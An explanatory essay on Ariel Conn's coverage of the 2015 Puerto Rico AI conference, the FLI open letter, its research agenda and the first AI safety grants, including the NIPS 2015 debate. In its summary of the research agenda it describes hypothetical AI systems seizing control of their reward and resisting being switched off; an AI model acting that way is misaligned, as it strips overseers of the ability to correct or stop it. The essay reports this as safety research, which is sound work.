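# Ariel Conn's coverage of the 2015 Puerto Rico AI conference and the Future of Life Institute's first AI safety grants

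## The conference, the open letter and the research agenda

Five founders, including the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, set up the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. Over the first weekend of January 2015, FLI gathered about 80 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of artificial intelligence. Within two weeks, the meeting had led to an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", a paper giving examples of that research, and a $10 million pledge from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, to fund the research. FLI used the money to start its first grant program for AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm.

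Ariel Conn wrote about the conference, the open letter and the research agenda for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the organisation behind them. Conn oversaw FLI's media and outreach from 2015 to 2019, according to the institute's *Ariel Conn* page, and by the end of 2016 had the title Director of Media and Communications. In a question-and-answer profile for FLI, Conn described earning a degree in English, working in advertising and marketing for a few years, then earning degrees in physics and geophysics and studying earthquakes for a couple of years before turning to science communication.

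Four of Conn's articles concern the conference, the debate around it or the grants. *The AI Wars* (2015) covers an argument among AI researchers at a machine-learning conference that December, and *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (2015) is FLI's year-end newsletter. The other two, from late 2016, profile researchers the grants supported. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (2016) is about Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the other is about Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons. In all four, Conn was writing for FLI about FLI's own work, so it helps to establish the events first, though much of the surviving record of them also comes from FLI.

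### The meeting in San Juan

The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from the evening of Friday 2 January to lunch on Monday 5 January. The Future of Life Institute said on its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) page that the goal was to identify research directions that could maximise the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls". In its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the institute counted 79 participants and thanked Tallinn for funding the event single-handedly.

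The guests were an unusual mix for the time. They included all three founders of DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought a year earlier. Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, was there too, as were Thomas Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, the presidents of two of the field's main scientific bodies. They met people who had been arguing for years that advanced AI could be dangerous, such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Economists, law professors, Google's general counsel and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge also attended.

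The program had four themes: the economics of AI, how and when people might build human-level AI, law and ethics, and the "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines able to improve themselves might rapidly surpass human ability. Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion. Both people Conn later profiled also spoke in San Juan: Russell gave one of the opening overview talks, and Roff spoke on law and ethics on the last morning.

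There is no evidence that Conn attended the San Juan conference. Conn is missing from both the attendee list, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), and FLI's long caption to the group photograph. Also missing from both are Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. *The AI Wars* presents them as the researchers least interested in preparing for human-level machines. The list has gaps (the writer Sam Harris sits in the front row of the photograph but has no entry), but because LeCun and Ng are absent from the caption too, they probably did not attend. Any agreement in San Juan was therefore among people who had accepted an invitation, and probably did not include two of the field's best-known sceptics.

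FLI admitted no journalists and held the discussions under what it called "Chatham House Rules". The usual Chatham House Rule lets participants repeat what they heard if they do not reveal who said it. FLI worded its version more strictly, so that nobody would share a talk or statement without the speaker's permission. A user of the forum LessWrong wrote in the post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"* that the organisers had not made the conference public until it was over.

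Outsiders therefore knew only what FLI and the participants chose to tell them. FLI's program links to slides for 13 of the 17 talks it lists. The four without slides include those by Musk and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. But there is no public transcript of the panel discussions or the breakout sessions on the beach, where people presumably disagreed with one another.

MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, published in summer 2015, includes one participant's recollection of the conference. The writer recalls arriving prepared for objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, and instead finding "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". The account is first-hand, but the writer was already convinced of the risk, and it was published the day before MIRI opened a fundraiser. The consensus it describes is also much weaker than the claim the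 writer had expected to defend.

### The open letter

The same weakness, or tact, marks the letter. It circulated at the conference, as an invited participant recorded on the site of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015), and became public on 11 January 2015. On that day the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge group that Tallinn had also co-founded, reported more than 70 signatories in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Three days later the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) put the number in the hundreds. FLI gave a total of 8,600 for the end of the year, and its page for the letter now shows 11,251. (That page also carries a publication date of 28 October 2015, which cannot be when the letter came out.)

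The open letter, on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) page, is a few paragraphs long. Most of it describes progress in AI and its possible benefits, including an end to disease and poverty. The signatories then recommend more research on making capable systems robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They do not ask for a law, a ban or a slowdown. The letter does not use the words "risk", "superintelligence" or "extinction"; the closest it comes to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) called the letter "rather modest" and compared it with an earlier article in which four of its signatories had worried about whether anyone could control AI in the long run.

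Press reports made the open letter, which thousands signed, sound more alarmed than it was. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) said the letter raised concerns including weapons that might kill indiscriminately, liability for driverless cars and the loss of control over AI systems. These concerns all appear in the paper attached to the letter, but not in the letter itself.

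FLI's list of prominent signatories includes Russell, Dietterich, Rossi and the DeepMind founders, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural-network methods behind the AI of the time. Musk, Stephen Hawking and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak drew the headlines. LeCun signed too, which shows how little the letter's wording demanded. Someone could regard human-level AI as too remote or too ill-defined to discuss and still agree that AI should do what people want. Ng is not on the list, but it names fewer than a hundred people, so he may still have signed.

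### The research priorities document

The attached paper contained more that readers could dispute. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015, drew on comments from the conference's attendees. It gave examples of worthwhile research, divided into short-term and long-term priorities, with repeated reminders that the list was not exhaustive.

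The short-term part begins with economics. Russell and colleagues asked which jobs automation will take, in what order, and what will happen to the wages of less skilled workers. They also asked whether education reform, infrastructure projects or a basic income would soften the effects, and whether GDP per head would still be a sensible measure in a heavily automated economy. They pointed out that unemployment differs from leisure, since research ties unemployment to unhappiness and isolation.

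The next part of the research agenda covers law and ethics. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits", so one question is what liability rules would allow the safer technology to survive. Another is how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring a person against near-certain, expensive damage to property. The questions on autonomous weapons are whether they could comply with humanitarian law, whether states could enforce a ban, and how to define "meaningful human control", the standard for how much human judgment must remain in the use of a weapon. The agenda cites Roff's work on that definition. It also covers privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists.

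The research agenda divides its computer science section into verification, validity, security and control. Russell and colleagues mentioned self-driving cars under every heading except security, where the example would also fit easily.

**Verification** ("Did I build the system right?") means proving that a system meets a formal requirement. The theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Suppose ψ is that the car can always stop before it reaches an obstacle in its lane, and φ includes the assumption that its brakes can slow it by 7 metres per second every second. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration, so at 30 metres per second the car needs about 64 metres of clear road, ignoring reaction time. An engineer can try to prove that the software never drives at that speed with less clear road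 ahead.

Engineers have produced such proofs for ordinary software, including a complete operating-system kernel called seL4. A car is harder because its designers only partly know the roads it will drive on, whereas they know the workings of the machine that runs a conventional program. If the software also learns, the available guarantees are statistical, roughly of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε". Even in artificially simple settings, these guarantees require prohibitive amounts of data to be meaningful.

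**Validity** is about whether the designers built the right system. A car with a correct proof can still do harm if the assumption φ is false. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1.5 metres per second every second. The braking distance is then 300 metres instead of about 64, and the proof no longer applies. The requirement ψ may also be wrong. A car that brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag can satisfy ψ and still get hit from behind. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It will dump the same dirt and clean it up repeatedly. A proof can't catch this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

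**Security** means preventing outsiders from deliberately manipulating the system. A stranger might, for example, send false commands to the car's brakes over a wireless link. The proof assumed, probably without stating it, that nobody was doing this, and a proof holds only if its assumptions do. Verification still helps because it removes many of the bugs that intruders exploit. Russell and colleagues expected AI to be used both to carry out attacks and to detect them.

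**Control** applies once the rest has failed: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" A person may approve each action (a human "in the loop") or supervise and step in when necessary ("on the loop"). For the car, the hard part is the handover. The software has to detect a situation it can't manage and return the wheel to a driver with enough time and attention to take it. The paper recommends automated vehicles as a test-bed for this.

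The long-term priorities concern systems that learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks, which overlaps with what others call artificial general intelligence. Russell and colleagues did not predict such systems, but argued that few experts would confidently call the probability negligible, because similar dismissals had been badly wrong before. Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. They also argued that a small probability justifies a modest investment, as a small probability of fire justifies home insurance. The comparison makes the research look somewhat more dependable than it was, since a homeowner knows what the policy pays out, while nobody in 2015 knew whether research done before such systems existed would apply to them. It still supports modest spending, which is all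 they used it to argue for.

The same four headings then come up again with harder problems. Verification has to cover systems that rewrite themselves, perhaps many times. Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this difficult, because a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, establish that another system like itself is reliable. Validity becomes the problem of value alignment, which means giving an AI system goals that match what people care about. Writing the goals out by hand looks hopeless, since even a literal rendering of the law would work badly without people to interpret it. Rewarding good behaviour could lead a clever system to seize control of the reward. One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had helped to invent, where a system infers what someone wants by watching what they do.

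Under security, Russell and colleagues considered "containers" for systems that nobody yet trusts. Under control, they discussed the argument that a capable system pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then complete the task. They called for work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist being switched off, and on the related tendency to gather resources. They also quoted a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still recommended more research. Some critics had already called the agenda "anti-AI", a label Russell and colleagues rejected in their conclusion.

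### Musk's pledge

FLI announced Musk's donation on 15 January 2015, four days after the letter. The robotics site Robohub published the announcement that day as Siegel (2015), *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, and CSER posted its own. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," Musk said, adding that he agreed with them and was "today committing" $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI would run the program, which eventually funded 37 teams. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy.

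The stated reason is based entirely on the signatures, but the letter can hardly have changed Musk's mind. Musk had signed it, had spoken at the conference and was already an adviser to CSER, and his entry in the attendee list mentions earlier public warnings about advanced AI. The letter gave a donor a long list of AI researchers to cite, most of whom had no record of such warnings.

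## How the grants were awarded and presented to the public

FLI opened the competition for Musk's money on 22 January 2015, a week after announcing the pledge, as Kumar recorded in *Grants Timeline* (2016). Researchers had until 1 March to send in a first proposal of 300 to 500 words, and FLI named the winners on 1 July.

### The call for proposals and the review

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set out the terms in its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). It planned to give away about $6 million in this first round, for projects lasting up to three years. Small groups could apply for project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000. Centre grants, of $500,000 to $1.5 million, were for new institutions studying AI policy. The research had to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities".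 It also accepted work on near-term problems if the solutions looked like first steps towards long-term ones, which left room for a good deal of conventional computer science.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to pay for research that government agencies would not, so it had to worry about applicants who relabelled their existing work. In the questions and answers in *An International Request for Proposals*, an imaginary applicant asks about repackaging a mainstream research program to fit the call. FLI called this "fishing for money" and said it would not fund such proposals, or renew them if it had funded one by mistake.

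The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million, according to its *AI grant results* (2015). Anonymous reviewers, mostly professors, selected roughly the strongest quarter, and those applicants wrote full proposals of up to 15 pages. A panel met in late June to choose the winners. On FLI's rounded figures, about one in eight applicants won a grant, including about half of those who reached the second stage.

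Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, served on the review panel while advising a prospective donor, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker created by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Amodei argued for 11 of the first-round proposals. Ten passed the first round, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believes, but is not certain, that the ten would have failed in the first round without his support.

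Tegmark signed the short notice of the results, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015). The longer press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, appears on FLI's site under Kumar's name (Kumar, 2015). Conn was not among the six people FLI listed for journalists to contact. Open Philanthropy noted that FLI was then an all-volunteer organisation with no public relations professional involved in the grants. Conn's articles therefore came after other people had presented the program to the press.

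### Six totals for one program

FLI and its donors published several figures for the size of the program, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Musk's whole pledge, for 2015 and later rounds |
| About $6 million | Musk's share of the 2015 round |
| $1,186,000 | Open Philanthropy's addition to the 2015 round |
| About $7 million | The awards FLI announced on 1 July 2015 |
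| $11 million | Apparently Musk's whole pledge plus Open Philanthropy's addition |
| $6.5 million | The 2015 round, according to a later FLI page |

The first five figures can be reconciled by addition, although neither FLI nor Open Philanthropy published the sums. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 make $7,186,000, which FLI rounded to $7 million. Musk's full $10 million pledge plus Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 makes $11,186,000, presumably the source of the headline on FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Anyone who read only that headline would have overestimated the awards by more than half, but the text below it puts them at about $7 million and mentions a "remaining $4M" for later.

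The $6.5 million figure is harder to explain. It comes from the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, which was written after the program had ended. FLI did not pay grantees directly but recommended awards to a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It reviewed the multi-year grants annually and had warned that it would probably cut or drop some of them. The lower figure may be what grantees eventually received rather than what FLI recommended in July, but this is a guess.

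Musk's money was also difficult to spend in full. Open Philanthropy explained that FLI had to pay out $2 million in each of three years, but the projects were due to start together and some would last only a year or two. If $500,000 of the first year's $2 million had gone to one-year projects, only $1.5 million of work would have continued into each of the next two years, leaving $1 million unspent. Open Philanthropy's money could cover the shorter projects. Its program officer, Howie Lempel, also helped rework the budgets of about ten projects, in some cases to spread them over three years. FLI reported spending $2.9 million on projects in 2015, roughly the sum of Musk's first $2 million and most of Open Philanthropy's grant, though the figure may include other work.

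FLI announced Open Philanthropy's contribution before the award was formally made. Good Ventures' grant record, *Future of Life Institute*, is dated August 2015. Open Philanthropy had expected more time to check the press release and took the blame for the misunderstanding. Some reporters missed its share of the funding. In *Fortune*, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015) named Open Philanthropy as a partner but attributed the whole $7 million to Musk's gift.

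### What the money paid for

The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a research centre on AI policy. This was the most the call for proposals allowed, and about a fifth of the money. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford would run the centre jointly with CSER in Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI.

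Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and CSER, and Musk was an adviser to CSER, so the biggest grant went partly to a group with close ties to the funders. The press release quoted Tallinn as a founder of FLI without mentioning his connection to CSER. Nothing suggests that the reviewers favoured the centre improperly, but FLI kept their names confidential, as scientific funders usually do, so outsiders can't easily tell how the panel handled these ties. Several other winners, including Dietterich, Rossi and Selman, had attended the San Juan conference.

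Four grants for conferences and education totaled $448,807. Wendell Wallach of Yale received $180,000 for workshops on controlling autonomous machines, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a meeting in Washington on AI and the future of work. Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality received $111,757 to teach reasoning skills to AI researchers, and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford received $88,050 for a summer program in the same subject. FLI had expected to spend about 15% of the money on education, but the share was about 6% even if all four grants are counted.

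That leaves 32 project grants and about $5.2 million, or an average of roughly $160,000 each. (These figures come from subtracting the other awards from $7,186,000.) Seven of the projects show how closely the awards followed the research agenda:

- Michael Webb of Stanford would study which taxes and subsidies work best as an economy approaches full automation, when a shrinking number of workers may have to support everyone else. This belongs to the agenda's economics section.
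- André Platzer would extend KeYmaera, a tool for proving that machines behave safely, to systems that use AI. Engineers had already applied it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. This is verification.
- Owain Evans of Oxford would write algorithms that infer what people want from what they do, while allowing for human failings. A system that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that someone who procrastinates doesn't care about the work. This is value alignment.
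- Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University would design systems that notice when they face something their designers never anticipated, then act cautiously and ask for help. The car whose brakes fail to grip on ice is this kind of problem, which involves both validity and control.
- Benjamin Rubinstein would build software to test how easily an attacker can mislead a system that learns. This is security.
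- Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon would enable robots to explain their decisions, so that people can correct them. This is control.
- Paul Christiano of Berkeley would study systems that do what a human operator would have done if consulted, without consulting the operator every time. The danger is that the system predicts the operator wrongly. This too is control.

FLI recommended $200,000 each for Dietterich and Veloso, according to its pages *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) and *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso* (Kumar, 2016). FLI's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* lists Christiano's award as $50,000, half the supposed minimum. Katja Grace's project AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive, received $49,310. Grace wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that this grant and a smaller one from Oxford would pay for one part-time researcher until September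 2016 and a few extras.

Selman's published summary began with the claim that there was a "general consensus" among AI researchers that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades. That claim deserved a challenge, because Grace's summary on the same page mentioned many experts who expected it within a century, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had declined to give a date.

### Evil robots in the headlines

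FLI announced the grants the week the film *Terminator Genisys* opened, and used the coincidence in its press release. "The danger with the Terminator scenario isn't that it will happen," Tegmark said in the release, but that it distracts from the real issues. The release then described research on explanation, economics and weapons. But its second paragraph cited Bill Gates, Musk and Hawking saying that powerful AI could have "potentially disastrous" consequences, so reporters could use the release to support either a calm story or a frightening one.

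Many headline writers chose a frightening angle. The headline of Business Insider's *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help* (2015) ended with the hope that AI "doesn't end up killing us all". A week later, the same outlet published *These are the research projects Elon Musk is funding* (Business Insider), whose headline gave the aim as making sure that AI "doesn't turn out evil". Even the Oxford Martin School, which housed Bostrom's institute at the time, has a news story on its site titled *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* (Oxford Martin School). That story later quotes Tegmark's remark about the Terminator.

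Alarming language about AI was in use before FLI's press release. In January, Quartz's *Elon Musk is spending $10 million to save us* called the threat "an evil robot takeover". Musk had also once compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", a phrase Business Insider repeated in July.

The researchers worry that AI could do harm without being evil, as when a robot vacuum cleaner dumps its dirt to clean it up again. Peter Asaro, who had a grant to study legal liability for AI, told a reporter in *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI* (Stanford CIS) that advanced AIs would be "largely indifferent to us" and could do great harm if people designed them badly.

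Some coverage did discuss the research itself. The Kurzweil Library's *Future of Life Institute awards $7M to explore artificial intelligence risks* (2015) put Tegmark's complaint about the Terminator in its subheading. Vanian asked who should get the ticket if a robot runs a red light, and quoted Daniel Dewey, who oversaw the grants for FLI. Dewey compared AI research to a nuclear power station, where one engineer makes the reactor more efficient and another makes sure it doesn't blow up. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported that Tegmark, Veloso and Dietterich also discussed the program on NPR's *On Point*.

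### Open Philanthropy's assessment

When it made its grant, Open Philanthropy praised the quality of the applications and the panel's decisions but had reservations about the process. FLI was asking it for money while also advising it on the proposals, and Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI's information had implied. FLI had also told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that long applications for small sums had driven away some strong teams, and thought this might partly explain why the winners included rather little work on deep learning, the neural-network approach that nearly all leading AI systems now use.

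Open Philanthropy reassessed the program after the projects had run for a year and a half. By FLI's count, the program had by then led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, though the workshop count includes those that grantees only took part in. Open Philanthropy thought the program had probably drawn researchers from neighbouring fields into safety work and made the subject more respectable, but was unsure how large these benefits were. It thought its own effect on the papers and workshops was fairly small, because the competition would have gone ahead without it.

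About eight of the 37 projects had been "below the bar" for funding before Open Philanthropy stepped in. Six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Across the whole program, Open Philanthropy considered four projects especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising and would probably not have happened otherwise. But eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and Open Philanthropy thought they might well have done similar work anyway. It had low confidence in these views because it had not studied the projects in depth.

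Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers relabeling their existing work as AI safety without changing it, a problem FLI had promised to screen out. It did not name the projects it had in mind. Many budgets were surprisingly small, at around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost.

Open Philanthropy's assessment is franker than anything FLI published about the grants, but Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the program and had an adviser on the panel. The assessment reports the judgments of Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before moving to Open Philanthropy. FLI staff also reviewed it before publication.

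### The 2018 round and the scale of funding now

FLI announced a second round of grants in July 2018, this time under Conn's own byline. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) listed ten grants of between $78,289 and $276,000. Conn explained near the end that both rounds came out of Musk's original $10 million, although the headline sounds like news of a new donation. If Musk supplied $6 million in 2015 and $2 million in 2018, the two rounds account for $8 million of the pledge, and Conn did not mention the rest.

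The second round focused more narrowly on artificial general intelligence. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received $276,000 to study how to control a theoretical "universal" AI, and The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to model what would make competing developers keep safety agreements. Evans and Stanford's Stefano Ermon won grants in both rounds.

Public funders have since begun supporting the field on a larger scale. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025, with partners that now include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute announced 60 awards from more than 800 applications and put the project's total support at £27 million. At about $1.30 to the pound, that is roughly five times what FLI announced in 2015, not adjusting for inflation. However, the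 £27 million is for the whole project, and the institute planned to open another round of applications that summer.

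## Conn's two accounts of 2015

Conn published *The AI Wars* on 17 December 2015 and *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* on 31 December. The first reports a debate among AI researchers and the second is a newsletter for FLI's supporters, but both give the same account of the year. In January, few AI researchers worried about safety. Then FLI held its conference, nearly everyone there signed the open letter, Musk gave $10 million and research began.

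In *The AI Wars*, Conn wrote that few researchers were worried at the start of the year, "but that all changed quickly". She attributed the change to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the conference, two open letters, warnings from Musk and Hawking, and Musk's gift. She also listed $15 million for the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the launch of OpenAI the week before, with $1 billion. Conn welcomed OpenAI because its researchers could address safety problems "as they come up". A few paragraphs later, she reported that many speakers thought this was exactly the wrong approach.

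In the newsletter, Conn gives the conference more of the credit, writing that "relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety" before it, but that by the end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter". "Everyone" can only mean the guests in San Juan, but because Conn had just mentioned AI researchers in general, a hurried reader could conclude that the whole field had signed. Conn also wrote that Musk announced the donation "at the end of the conference", although FLI made it public ten days later.

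The rest of the newsletter shows how much recruiting FLI and its allies did after San Juan. Russell spoke to about 500 people at a large AI conference in January. Richard Mallah ran an FLI booth at a machine-learning conference in July, and the FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna held dinners to introduce grantees to other researchers. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers, including LeCun, signed FLI's July letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Its demands went well beyond those of the January letter, but they concerned weapons rather than AGI.

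### The debate at "Algorithms Among Us"

*The AI Wars* covers "Algorithms Among Us", a symposium on the social effects of machine learning. It took place in Montreal that December, during the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS). Michael Osborne of Oxford, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and Adrian Weller of Cambridge organised it. All three are on the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories to the open letter.

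A week before the article appeared, Conn (2015) announced in *NIPS Symposium 2015* that FLI was a co-sponsor of the symposium, and the newsletter lists Conn among three people from FLI who "helped organize" it. Conn's part may have been small, since CSER's *NIPS 2015* page thanks Krakovna and Conn for "their help organizing and designing the webpage", which might refer only to the webpage. Even so, Conn mentioned neither the sponsorship nor this help in *The AI Wars*.

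FLI's role became harder to see as the article spread. Conn shortened it for the Huffington Post, and the text of that version does not name FLI. In Zimbabwe, The Herald's *Battlelines drawn in artificial intelligence war* reproduced the short version almost word for word and credited it to Reuters. Readers could not tell from The Herald's text that the article came from an organisation that had sponsored the debate.

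LeCun and Ng spoke on a panel about whether, how and when human-level AI would arrive. Conn reported that LeCun did not want to discuss human-level intelligence "because I don't know what that means really". Both thought there might be another "AI winter", in which research stalls for years or decades.

LeCun also made an argument that did not depend on timing. He said that people harm one another because of basic instincts, which machines would not have, and that he could think of no reason to build self-preservation or curiosity into a machine. The paper attached to FLI's own letter contains a counterargument, that almost any task gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, but nobody in Conn's article makes it. LeCun might have replied that designers could easily prevent this, but the article does not cover that disagreement.

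Conn summarized Ng's argument less accurately. She wrote that Ng had compared concerns about human-level AI to worries about the difficulties of travelling to the star system Alpha Centauri. But Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reported that Ng had previously compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and that in Montreal he changed Mars to Alpha Centauri. The difference matters because people would have to work on the difficulties of the journey first. A colony would become overcrowded only long after people had arrived, when the colonists would know far more about the problem than anyone on Earth does now.

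According to Krakovna, Ng's main argument was that even "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records, cannot predict five years ahead, so longer forecasts are useless. Shanahan replied that if nobody can predict beyond five years, nobody can rule out general AI in twenty. Shanahan was right that Ng's argument gives no reason to think AGI is distant, but his reply does not show that research begun in 2015 would help with machines that nobody could yet describe. Conn left out this exchange, which is probably the best argument in either account. Conn also left out LeCun's comparison of AI progress to crossing mountains in fog, with some peaks in view and an unknown number behind them. LeCun's comparison means that the distance is unknown, whereas Conn wrote that he and Ng both considered AGI "so distant".

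Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, came closest to explaining why starting research early could be useful. Conn quoted him as saying that it would be better to prepare ahead of time than "after you already need some good answers", and that early work would provide a framework for building smarter AI. Krakovna's account includes his examples: keeping a system's goals stable, making it interruptible, containing it, and turning thought experiments like those in Bostrom's book into formal problems. Researchers could begin on all of these without knowing when AGI would arrive.

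Legg also called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". Conn presented this as a comment on how profound the effects of advanced AI could be. Krakovna took him to mean that, as the sceptics also held, the risks were not imminent in the way the media usually portrayed them, but that the research problems deserved more thought and money.

Gary Marcus of New York University said people needed to prepare for "better AI" as well as for AGI, because problems of security and risk had already appeared. This is a good reason to fund safety research, even for someone who thinks AGI is centuries away.

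The speakers came closest to agreement on jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT professor and FLI adviser, argued that technology was advancing faster than skills, organisations and institutions could adapt. Ng said that "the biggest challenge is the challenge of unemployment". LeCun was less worried because the world had recovered from the job losses that followed the steam engine. Conn reported that Brynjolfsson and Ng rejected the comparison because technology now changes much faster. Speakers mentioned a basic income and paying people to return to school.

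Bostrom thought the arrival of thinking machines would be more like the rise of the human species than the steam engine. But he was the most cheerful about unemployment, pointing out that aristocrats, children and retirees enjoy themselves without jobs. Those groups live on savings or other people's money, so his example assumes that something like a basic income already exists.

The argument about the steam engine may not have happened quite as written. CSER's program lists Brynjolfsson on the first panel and LeCun and Ng on the second and third, so Brynjolfsson and LeCun never shared a panel, though either could have spoken from the audience. In the Huffington Post version, Conn added a note, absent from the original article, that the highlights were arranged by topic and not necessarily in order.

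### Conn's treatment of the sceptics

The full title, *The AI Wars: The Battle of the Human Minds to Keep Artificial Intelligence Safe*, makes LeCun and Ng sound like opponents of safety. Conn then calls those who had not joined the "AI-safety-research-is-needed camp" "stragglers of equally staggering intellect". The compliment is generous, but "stragglers" implies that LeCun and Ng were going the same way as everyone else and had fallen behind, when they had reasons for not going that way.

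The word fits LeCun especially badly, since he had signed both of FLI's letters that year. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning professor who spoke on the first panel, wrote in *machine learning futures 1* (2016) that LeCun had also proposed a meeting on the future of AI, to take place in New York that January. Conn wrote that LeCun and Ng "didn't want to waste time" considering AGI. But CSER's program lists them both on the panel about human-level AI and on an after-dinner panel about research priorities in case it succeeds.

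The body of the article is fairer than its framing. Conn quoted the sceptics at some length and reported that Ng was "actually glad" others were studying the ethics of AI. Conn also concluded that the participants had agreed surprisingly often, that many researchers "still aren't worried", and that they mostly disagreed about when to start safety work, not whether to do it. Even this last conclusion overstates Ng's disagreement. According to Krakovna, he told the symposium that someone should be working on long-term safety, though it was not his cup of tea.

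The Huffington Post version is less fair. Conn kept the title and the word "stragglers" but cut Ng's support for the research, LeCun's argument about instincts, and the passage on how often the participants agreed.

### Whether researchers changed their minds

The best evidence for Conn's claim that opinion changed comes from people who were at the San Juan conference. Open Philanthropy, which sent someone, thought the conference had led many prominent people with no previous interest in AI safety to take the issue more seriously. However, this judgment is about invited guests and comes from an organisation that went on to fund FLI's grants.

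Signatures are weaker evidence, because signing the letter meant agreeing to so little. Bart Selman contributed to the letter, but the month it came out he told Popular Science that a takeover by superintelligent AI was "not that big of a worry for us", and that studying the possibility was a job for "a few people" (*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). He said the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press. In March, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another signatory, said of losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen" (Sherman, *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, 2015).

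Some researchers had also decided to join the debate before FLI's conference. Lawrence recalled several people agreeing at the NIPS banquet in December 2014 that if the inventors of the new methods did not discuss the public's fears, someone else would. The researchers did not share those fears, and Lawrence wrote that they had found the comparison of their work to a demon ridiculous.

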